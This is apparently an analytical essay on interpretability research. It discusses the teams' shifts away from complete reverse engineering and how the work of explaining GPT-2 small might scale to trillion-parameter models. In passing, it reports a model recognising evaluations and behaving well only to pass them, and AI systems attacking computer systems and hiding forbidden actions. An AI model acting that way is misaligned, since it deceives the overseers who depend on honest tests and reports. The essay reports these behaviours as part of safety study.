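The opposing view is that people did try and then moved on because the results were poor. Google DeepMind's team says it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, its own and other people's. Three of the eight people who signed the post, Nanda, Conmy and McDougall, had earlier done some of the best-known work on GPT-2 small, so they were judging the difficulty from experience.

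The team's disappointment had much to do with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent most of 2024. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls learning little in the first half of that year. The team could improve the reconstruction scores but didn't know what better scores would allow anyone to do. When it tried practical tasks, the results were mixed. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model.

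Gao interprets the record differently. Gao's team trained sparse models in which half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a single head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels) are enough for behaviours roughly as complex as choosing the right name, and the circuits pass a somewhat stricter test. Gao thinks this kind of work could lead to an interpretable model with GPT-1's ability, which would help with GPT-2. This is real progress, but it comes from training new models to be readable, which Gao admits makes the comparison harder. It doesn't show that effort spent on the original GPT-2 small now yields more.

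Both explanations can be partly right. Poor returns explain why people moved away from sparse autoencoders after doing a great deal of work on them. They explain less convincingly why people neglected whole-model accounts of GPT-2 small, because so few people attempted one that nobody knows what the returns would have been.

### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI and measures progress with "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for those problems.

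Its leading example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it as the model ran, which raised the rate to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

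The team cites both difficulty and urgency as reasons for its change. The difficulties it lists include superposition, self-repair and reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing. It also points out that modern systems generate long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes the whole process much more complicated than one pass through a network. It takes the possibility of human-level AI within two to five years seriously enough to prefer work that would produce results in that time. But it says it would want frequent, practical tests of progress even if such AI were 20 years away, so urgency cannot be the whole explanation.

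The announcement is weaker evidence about GPT-2 small than about ambitious interpretability in general. The team gives GPT-2 small as an example of a setting it does not recommend by default, because discoveries there may be quirks that don't carry over to frontier models. This objection is about the model's relevance and doesn't show that the model is too hard to reverse engineer. The team also prefers settings that few people have explored, since these have more easy discoveries left. By that criterion GPT-2 small is a poor choice however tractable it is, because it is the best-studied small language model.

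The team's working rules also favour short projects. It aims to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory idea is promising, and advises researchers to extend that period at most once unless they find a proxy task. These rules prevent people from wasting months, but an attempt to explain all of GPT-2 small might need years before it helped with any practical task.

One commenter thought this way of choosing projects would steer people away from important science. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team thinks some researchers should continue with ambitious reverse engineering, and says it cannot rule out success with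 more time and investment.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had previously aimed to understand fully how models work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

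Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. These needs would have drawn researchers away from long-term work even if that work had been going well.

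Difficulty also played a part. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, while methods that translate internal activity into text have made better progress. A team choosing between the two has to consider how soon it needs results and which approach is likely to produce them. The announcement doesn't show how much each consideration affected the choice.

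The two changes of course are therefore evidence of both difficulty and urgency, with difficulty more prominent at Google DeepMind and urgency at Anthropic. They suggest that complete explanations of frontier models are unlikely to arrive soon enough for these teams. They are much weaker evidence about whether a well-staffed team could completely reverse engineer GPT-2 small in several years, because neither team had been making such an attempt.

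Opinions differ on the field's prospects. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

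## Measuring the job by parameters, neurons and active neurons

Even if researchers knew how much work a full account of GPT-2 small would take, they would need a scaling variable, a quantity with which the work is assumed to grow, to estimate the work for a larger model. The simplest candidates come from a model's specifications, and they give very different estimates.

### GPT-2 small and a trillion-parameter model

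Companies rarely publish the dimensions of their frontier models, so an open model makes a better comparison. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, and NVIDIA (2026) gives its release date as 29 April 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so unlike GPT-2 small, it runs only some of its neurons on each token. According to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2.6*), it has 61 layers, all but one of which divide their neurons into 384 groups of 2,048, called experts. A component called a router picks eight experts for each token, and one further "shared" expert processes every token, so only 32 billion parameters are in use for any one token.

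The card doesn't give the number of neurons, but it follows from the dimensions. The total is 47.3 million (60 × 385 × 2,048), leaving out the one layer without experts and assuming the shared expert is the same size as the others. About 1.1 million of these (60 × 9 × 2,048) run on each token.

| Quantity | GPT-2 small | Kimi K2.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1 trillion | 8,000 |
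| Neurons | 36,864 | 47.3 million | 1,300 |
| Parameters used per token | 124 million | 32 billion | 260 |
| Neurons run per token | 36,864 | 1.1 million | 30 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 3,904 | 27 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 7,168 | 9 |
| Layers | 12 | 61 | 5 |

If a complete account of GPT-2 small took 100 person-years, an equally complete account of K2.6 would take about 500 if the work grew in proportion to the number of layers, and about 800,000 if it grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

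K2.6 has more parameters per neuron than GPT-2 small because its neurons are bigger. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights, half for reading the residual stream and half for writing to it. A neuron in K2.6 has two sets of weights for reading the stream, whose results it multiplies, and a third set for writing to it. Its stream is also wider, so it has 3 × 7,168 = 21,504 weights, 14 times as many as a neuron in GPT-2 small.

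The ratios also change with the choice of large model. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls K3, the successor to K2.6, by far the biggest open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, 92 of which each have 896 experts and two shared ones. K3 is therefore about 22,500 times the size of GPT-2 small by parameters and 6,900 times by neurons. From K2.6 to K3, parameters rose 2.8-fold but neurons rose more than fivefold, because K3 compresses the stream to half its width before it reaches the experts. The number of neurons can thus grow faster or more slowly than the number of parameters from one model to the next.

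### What each count assumes

Measuring the job by parameters assumes that every weight adds the same amount of work. This would suit an explanation that went through the network weight by weight. But a neuron that raises the scores of year tokens needs much the same description whether it has 1,536 weights or 21,504, so the parameter count exaggerates the difference between the models if the explanation describes what each neuron does.

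Measuring the job by neurons assumes that each neuron needs one description. At ten minutes per description, the work would take one person three working years for GPT-2 small and 3,900 for K2.6. Using language models to write the descriptions would replace much of that labour with computing costs, but those would also grow with the number of neurons.

Some neurons, however, take almost no work to explain. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) studied OPT, a family of models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters, and recorded only whether each neuron was active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on a large and varied collection of text, so one line is enough to describe what each of them does on such text. Many of the other neurons in the early layers simply detected a particular token or short phrase. An estimate based on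 the total number of neurons would assign all of these as much work as the neurons that compare years.

Attention heads are the natural unit for a survey like the one that labelled all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. By that measure, K2.6 is only 27 times as big a job as GPT-2 small. This assumes that heads are comparable across models and that each head in the larger model has no more separate functions than one in GPT-2 small. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, the heads use a newer mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention, so methods developed for GPT-2's heads may not work on them.

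With existing tools, a wider layer takes more work to explain, because it needs a larger transcoder and produces more features to label. The number of layers would be a sensible measure if a tool could explain a whole layer at once, with the same amount of work whatever the layer's width. Depth may matter more for accuracy than for labour. If every layer's replacement added an error of equal size, the total error would grow about 2.3-fold from 12 layers to 61 if the errors were in unrelated directions, and about fivefold if they were in the same direction.

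None of these counts depends on what the model has learned. SemiAnalysis reports that Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code have the same architecture, so all three have the same ratios to GPT-2 small, whatever their later training added. A copy of K2.6 with random weights would also have these ratios, even though it would have learned nothing to explain.

### Pairs of parts

A list of parts doesn't explain how they work together. If any two parts can interact, n parts have

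n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs, so ten times as many parts means about 100 times as many pairs. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and K2.6 has 7.6 million, which is 740 times as many. For neurons, the numbers are 679 million and 1.1 quadrillion, a ratio of 1.6 million. Someone who checked one pair of neurons per second, without stopping, would finish GPT-2 small in 22 years and K2.6 in 35 million.

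These numbers are upper limits, partly because parts of the same layer cannot feed into one another. Excluding those pairs removes 8% of the total in GPT-2 small and less than 2% in K2.6. In a mixture-of-experts model, two neurons can affect the same computation only if the router has chosen both their experts. On any one token, K2.6 runs 30 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so it has about 900 times as many pairs of active neurons, compared with 1.6 million times as many pairs when all neurons are counted.

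Most of the remaining pairs probably don't matter, although even Turner and colleagues' one-layer model had more useful connections than parameters. How the work scales depends on how many important partners each neuron has. If each has about 100 regardless of the model's size, the number of important pairs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. If the number of partners grows with the model, the number of pairs grows faster. Researchers could find out which is true by counting the useful connections in several models that differ only in size.

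Interactions among larger groups look even worse at first. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) imagine training as a process that sorts neurons into groups, each with its own function and a fixed share of the neurons, and count the ways to do this. If one group contains a tenth of the neurons, there are 10 ways to choose it from 10 neurons, 190 from 20, and 91,390 from 40. They suggest that this rapid growth is why larger models take longer to settle into a stable pattern of activity.

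The work of explaining a trained model would not necessarily grow as explosively as the number of possible groupings. A trained model has only one grouping, which a researcher can describe by listing the groups each neuron belongs to. That list grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. The number of possible groupings would matter only if the researcher had to search them blindly, but the neurons' activity provides plenty of clues.

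### How many neurons matter at once

A large model may use only a small share of its neurons on any given token, in which case the number that matter on each token might be a better measure than the total number of neurons. In Tigges and colleagues' study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. That result supports Goodfire's case that neurons are readable, but it comes from a single model.

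inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that they run all their neurons on every token. The test keeps the most strongly activated neurons on each token and sets the others to zero. Instead of fixing the share of neurons to keep, inneratom-ai fixed the damage at a 2.9% rise in loss, and looked for the smallest share that stayed within it. A model with a loss of 2.00, for example, could go up to 2.058.

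In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the 270-million-parameter model to 21.5% in the 27-billion-parameter one. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. In the other three dense families, Qwen3, OLMo and Granite, the share also fell with size and the number rose. The number also rose between two mixture-of-experts Granite models, mostly because the larger one has more layers.

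Other researchers disagree about how reliably the share of active neurons falls as models grow. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how much of the MLPs' activity they could set to zero while keeping at least 99% of a model's accuracy on nine sets of questions. Larger models in the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families generally tolerated more zeros, which supports inneratom-ai's result. But the tolerable share of zeros also depended on the task and on how the developers had trained the model. In LLaDA-8B, which fills in a whole passage gradually instead of writing one token after another, the tolerable share in the neurons' activity ranged from 51% on one set of questions to 83% on another.

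Luo and colleagues found that a model's size has almost no effect on its share of active neurons. They trained their own models, with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and similar proportions, and estimated the limit that each model's share would approach with unlimited training data. From the smallest model to the largest, this limit fell by 2.7 percentage points with SiLU, an activation function common in current models, and rose by 1.7 points with ReLU. A later ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters fitted the same pattern, with a limit of about 6.5%. The activation function, the amount of training data, and the ratio of a model's width to its depth did affect the share.

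The two results may be compatible. Luo and colleagues compared models that differ only 12-fold in size, while the Gemma 3 models differ 100-fold, and a slow decline is easy to miss over a short range. Luo and colleagues also set a stricter damage limit, roughly 0.01 of loss compared with 0.058 in the example above. Either way, larger models use more neurons per token. That number grows as fast as the total number of neurons if the share of neurons used stays constant, and more slowly, but still a great deal, if the share falls as in Gemma 3.

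The exact counts depend on the method. Luo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which neurons to drop. A rule based on the size of each neuron's output, with a separate threshold for each layer, did less harm than keeping a fixed number of the strongest activations. A better selection rule might find that models need fewer neurons than inneratom-ai reports. The limit of 2.9% is also relative to the model's own loss, so the allowed increase is smaller for a better model. For example, a loss of 3.00 may rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2.00 may rise by only 0.058. This tighter limit could explain part of the increase with model size.

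In mixture-of-experts models, the share of neurons kept depends on whether the shared expert is counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, the share rose to about 18% of active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

The neurons in experts can also look simpler than they are. Each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so its neurons respond to few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent simplicity in those models therefore came from the sorting. A full explanation would have to cover the router's choices as well as the neurons.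 inneratom-ai did not test the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

### Extrapolating to a trillion parameters

Suppose that the number of neurons needed per token, N, follows a power law in the number of parameters, P:

N = cPᵅ

where c is a constant. An exponent α of 1 would mean that N grows as fast as the model, and 0 that it doesn't grow at all. In Gemma 3, P rises 100-fold and N rises 20.5-fold, so

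α = ln 20.5 / ln 100 ≈ 0.66

K2.6 has about 8,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. If the same law held over that range, K2.6 would need 8,000 to the power of 0.656, or about 360, times as many neurons per token. The same calculation for the smallest and largest models in each family gives the following estimates.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Exponent | Rise for 8,000 times the parameters |
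|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 0.66 | 360-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 0.57 | 170-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 0.43 | 50-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 0.24 | 9-fold |

Every estimate is far below 8,000, so the work should grow much more slowly if it scales with active neurons than if it scales with parameters. But the estimates span a 40-fold range, and there is little reason to trust any one of them.

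A power law fits any two points exactly, so the endpoints cannot show whether the trend follows one or bends in between. The Granite models differ only fourfold in size, and the calculation extends their trend to a factor of 8,000. Over that range, rounding alone puts the final estimate between 7 and 11, because a reported rise of 1.4 could be from 1.35 to 1.45. The families also differ in design. Granite's 2-billion-parameter model needs more neurons than OLMo's 7-billion-parameter one, so parameter count alone does not predict how many neurons a model needs.

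The Gemma estimate also gives an impossible answer for K2.6 if we assume that GPT-2 small needs about 14,000 neurons per token, as the smallest Gemma model does. That assumption is reasonable because the two models have nearly the same number of neurons in total, about 37,000. A 360-fold rise from 14,000 is about 5 million, but K2.6 runs only 1.1 million neurons on each token. The trend comes from dense models, whereas most of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model are idle at any moment.

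Counting only the parameters active on each token reduces the size ratio from 8,000 to about 260, and the four exponents then give increases of 4-fold to 38-fold. As another rough estimate, K2.6 would need about 130,000 neurons if it needed the same share of its active neurons (12%) as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That is nine to ten times the number assumed for GPT-2 small. These lower figures are more plausible for K2.6, but they still rely on measurements of much smaller models.

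### One prediction or the whole model

The number of active neurons indicates how much work it takes to explain what the model does on one token. The next token may use different neurons. In K2.6, for example, the router can choose other experts. At most 1.1 million of K2.6's neurons are involved at any one position, but an account of the whole model has to cover all 47.3 million, about 43 times as many.

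Dense models have a similar gap. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 of its 1.3 million neurons on a typical token, but not always the same ones. If each token used a random 21.5% of the neurons, ten tokens would involve 91% of them at least once. Real text surely produces more overlap, so coverage would grow more slowly. The study reports how many neurons each token needs but not how much the sets overlap, which we would need to know to relate the two measures.

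The count can also understate or overstate the work of explaining one prediction. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, each with its own active neurons. For a 14-token sentence like the one about Mary and John, the largest Gemma model would need about 4 million neuron activations in total. But many of them may be irrelevant to the choice between two names. According to inneratom-ai, the research group Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful, so a narrow question may need only a small fraction of the neurons needed to keep the overall loss low.

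Someone investigating a single harmful output would care most about how much work it takes to explain one prediction, and could benefit if larger models do use a smaller share of their neurons for each prediction. Complete reverse engineering would benefit much less. Researchers could reuse their explanation of a neuron whenever it became active, but they would still have to explain the neurons that matter on only one token in a million.

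## Measuring the job by features, knowledge and length of description

Counting what a model has learned would give a closer measure of how much there is to explain than counting its parts, and the obvious unit is the feature. Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in advance, so they can't infer from it how many features a layer has. But they can measure how the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows.

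### Dictionary size, computation and error

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a layer with only 512 neurons. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model.

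The computation needed is proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. With the best combination of the two for each computation budget, the training loss, which combines reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation reduced it by about the same proportion. As the budget increased, the best number of entries grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

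Gao and colleagues fitted a more detailed law to dictionaries for GPT-4. If n is the number of entries and k the number active at once, then

error = B + A / n^α

where A, B and α all depend on k. An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activations. For k = 32, their fitted values give

error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 / n^0.163

A dictionary of 1 million entries would have an error of 0.36, and one of 16 million an error of 0.30. Halving the part of the error that depends on the number of entries takes about 70 times as many entries. The other part, 0.20, is the minimum error for any dictionary with 32 active entries. Gao and colleagues had not expected a minimum, and suggest that some of the activity may be noise or have a structure that a sparse dictionary can't capture.

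They also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as their dictionaries grew. This is good evidence that larger models have more features, but it doesn't show how many more a particular model has.

Later studies found similar diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) measured how much of the variation in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B its dictionaries reproduced. A dictionary with about 16,000 entries reproduced 65.3%, and three doublings in size raised this to 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0%. Each doubling also required about twice as many different activations to train on. The fitted limit for an unlimited dictionary and unlimited data was 76%.

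The rate of improvement also depends on the layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that the shape of a layer's activations helped to predict how quickly larger dictionaries reduced the error. In a separate experiment with artificial data, the error fell more slowly when the data varied in more independent ways, and more curved data left a larger error at the largest dictionary size tested. A sum of a few straight directions can only approximate a curved surface, so some of the remaining error may not come from missing features.

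### The boroughs of London

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary for features that stood for individual boroughs, and found them for only about 60%. The model clearly had information about the others, but the dictionary had no separate features for them.

The missing concepts tend to be rare. The researchers looked for entries for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, 100 to 200 of each, and compared the results with how often the words appeared in text. Only about 12 million of the 34 million entries were live, meaning active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary with N live entries had an even chance of including a concept that made up slightly less than one in N tokens. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens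 would take about a billion live entries.

That would be about 83 times the 12 million. If the training data must grow in proportion to the number of entries, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the computation would grow with the square of that number, or about 6,900-fold. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed for GPT-4 dictionaries grew more slowly, roughly as the number of entries raised to the power 0.65, which would make the increase in computation about 1,500-fold. But they point out that this slower growth can't continue indefinitely, because each entry would eventually have almost no training data.

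These figures are for a single layer. Templeton and colleagues think the full number of features is probably orders of magnitude larger than the number they found. They expect that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model did, unless someone invents a more efficient method.

A concept without its own entry may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Anyone who counts features therefore has to decide how common a concept must be to need its own entry, much as the editor of an English dictionary decides which rare words to leave out.

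### When one feature becomes eleven

The 1-million-entry dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco. The 4-million-entry dictionary had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. This is called feature splitting. The model was the same each time, so the increase came from the choice of dictionary.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The loss recovered rose from 91.5% with the smallest dictionary to 98.0% with the largest, so a 128-fold increase in size removed about three quarters of the unrecovered loss.

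Some of the additional entries were new. Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the one with 768, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Others were more specific versions or combinations of entries in the smaller dictionary. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description uses two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine entries, one for every combination, each description uses only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours nine entries, even though there are only six basic properties.

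Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. They concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

Curved features can inflate the count further. If a feature can take any position on a circle, an autoencoder may use many entries for it, each covering a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated a case in which adding entries for a curved feature kept helping as the dictionary grew. In that simulation, a dictionary of 100 million entries represented only 3 million features, because almost all the other entries went to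 a single curved one. They don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. In some of their tests with artificial features, adding entries stopped helping early.

Many features also appear to be stable across dictionary sizes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in their dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. The larger dictionaries had a similar number of broad features and many more narrow ones. Some broad features that had split reappeared at larger sizes. The splitting disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries more active entries, so it may have been partly caused by too strict a limit on them.

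If Peng and colleagues are right, and if their results carry over to models that write text, features are real units and larger dictionaries find more of them. This would answer the objection that features are only a product of the method, but it would not tell us how many features there are, because the number found was still growing at the largest dictionary size they tried.

Any ratio between two models is therefore a guess. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries, about 340 times as many as the 98,304 in the largest GPT-2 small dictionary of Leask and colleagues, but this ratio mostly reflects research budgets. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of the width of its residual stream. The trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 has a stream 9.3 times as wide as GPT-2 small's and about five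 times as many layers. If the number of features in each layer followed the same rule, K2.6 would have about 87 times as many features per layer as GPT-2 small and about 440 times as many overall.

### How many facts fit in a model

Another approach is to measure how much factual knowledge a model can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on artificial facts and estimated a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data, which a model can only memorise, and estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models.

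The artificial facts are often short biographies of invented people. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), one such biography contains about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name.

| | GPT-2 small | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 31 megabytes | 250 gigabytes |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 56 megabytes | 450 gigabytes |
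| Biographies at 2 bits per parameter | 5.2 million | 42 billion |

GPT-2 small could therefore store roughly a thousandth of the 40 gigabytes of text it was trained on. A person checking one biography a minute would need 44 working years to get through everything it could store, and about 350,000 for K2.6.

These are upper limits, and real models may store much less. The 2-bit figure applies when each fact appears about 1,000 times during training. With 100 repetitions it drops to about 1 bit, and most facts on the web probably appear far less often than that in GPT-2 small's training data.

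The true capacity could also be higher. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise a given number of random facts, from 45 to 49,920. The number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width, so each fixed increase in width multiplied the capacity. But they counted the embedding table separately, and it grew with the number of facts. The exponential growth also can't continue indefinitely, because a parameter stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information.

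Tests on real facts support a link between knowledge and size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions of varying obscurity, such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known researcher works on. Scores rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token. This is a reason to use the ratio of total parameters, 8,000, when comparing the knowledge of K2.6 and GPT-2 small.

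### Whether an explanation must list the facts

An explanation of a language model might describe how the model stores and retrieves facts without listing them, just as a person can explain how a telephone directory works without reading out the numbers. The facts would stay in the weights as a lookup table. The amount of work would then depend on the number of retrieval mechanisms, which might be much the same for a thousand facts as for a billion.

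How much of the model's table of stored facts an explanation must include depends on the standard. Someone who wants to write a program that talks, as Bushnaq does, could leave most of the table empty. Someone who wants to reproduce the model's loss needs the entries, because the model uses them to predict text, but doesn't have to read them. Someone who wants to predict what the model will do on arbitrary inputs does have to read them, because a general account of retrieval won't reveal, for example, that GPT-2 small has stored the wrong birthplace for someone.

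The main safety objection to leaving the table unread is that it could contain more than facts. A model might store a rule such as "when this phrase appears, behave differently" the same way it stores a capital city. A researcher who doesn't read the table would have to show that it contains no such rules, which could take almost as much work as reading it.

Facts and rules can also be hard to separate. Basareh and colleagues found that their models could store more facts when the facts had a logical structure. For example, if A is next to B, then B is next to A, so a model that learns this rule needs to store only one of the two facts. An explanation would have to distinguish the answers the model looks up from those it works out.

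A lookup table is a legitimate part of an explanation if researchers can find it in the weights, read any entry and show that the model uses it only for retrieval. They can't yet do this for GPT-2 small, because nobody has fully traced how it recalls a fact.

### Description length

Description length puts mechanisms and facts on one scale. It is the number of bits in the shortest explanation, written in an agreed language, that reproduces a model's behaviour to an agreed accuracy. One can divide it into three parts:

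total length = mechanisms + stored facts + exceptions

A mechanism is something the model can reuse, such as continuing a repeated phrase. It takes the same space in the explanation however often the model uses it. Each independent fact and each exception to a rule takes additional space.

A natural hypothesis is that the mechanisms grow slowly with a model's size, while memorised detail grows roughly in proportion to it. To use invented numbers, suppose an account of GPT-2 small took 1,000 pages, with 100 on mechanisms and 900 listing facts. If the mechanisms grew tenfold and the facts 8,000-fold, an account of K2.6 would have 1,000 pages on mechanisms and 7.2 million pages of facts. The whole account would be about 7,200 times as long, but the part a person has to understand would be only ten times as long, provided the facts can stay in a lookup table.

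Li's results give the hypothesis some support. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, skills such as reasoning, and language. By one estimate Li cites, the ability developers can fit into a given number of parameters doubles about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had followed this trend, scores on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, the measured rise was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers have therefore learned to fit more skill, but not noticeably more facts, into the same number of parameters.

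However, this evidence comes from test scores, not from studying the models' internals. A skill that fits into fewer parameters may not have a shorter description, and denser use of the parameters might even make the skill harder to understand. At least some mechanisms, such as successor heads, recur in models of very different sizes. But a frontier model can do many things that GPT-2 small can't, such as prove theorems, and nobody has counted how many new mechanisms these abilities require.

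Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised individual texts until they reached capacity. With more training data, the models memorised less about each text and relied more on general patterns. The balance between mechanisms and memorised detail therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so two models of the same size could have quite different descriptions.

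Description length is also flawed in practice because no general procedure can find the shortest description. Researchers can only measure the length of an explanation they have found, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. An explanation built from poorly chosen parts can be longer than the model's list of weights, as happened with Turner and colleagues' one-layer model.

A short description isn't necessarily easy to find, either. The weights of ARC's 432-parameter network take up less than two kilobytes, so no explanation of what it computes needs to be long, but ARC still couldn't explain it fully. Length is a better guide to how much work an explanation takes to write and check than to how much it takes to discover.

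### Does the dataset set the difficulty?

In November 2026, testingthewaters published a post whose title states that datasets determine the difficulty of interpretability. It responded to Goodfire's claim that neurons are mostly readable. The argument is narrower than the title. It concerns the text on which researchers test an explanation, since an explanation that works on ordinary documents may fail on unusual ones.

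The post proposes testing explanations on several kinds of difficult text:

- puzzles with new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt
- random words and glitch tokens
- the instructions that developers give their models
- prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

It also suggests testing an explanation's usefulness by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Karvonen and colleagues' AI agents failed a test of this kind.

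The post contains no measurements, but other studies show that the choice of text matters. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of equal size on one layer of one model, using three kinds of text. The dictionaries reproduced 66.7% of the variation for mathematics, 68.0% for web pages and 71.6% for Python code. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections of text, only 26% to 59% of the directions matched.

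The network matters too. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in one family needed larger dictionaries, even though the models shared a training setup. The title's strong claim is therefore wrong if it means the network makes no difference. But the narrower argument is sound, and it affects the yardstick argument. K2.6 might be only slightly harder to explain than GPT-2 small on children's stories. The gap would probably be much larger on the full range of text that people give to K2.6, including long programs and mathematical proofs that GPT-2 small can't follow.

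### The candidates compared

Nobody has fully explained two language models of different sizes, so we can't check which of these quantities the amount of work scales with. The ratios below compare Kimi K2.6 with GPT-2 small.

| Scaling variable | What it measures | Estimated ratio | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | All the numbers set by training | 8,000 | Assumes that every weight adds equal work |
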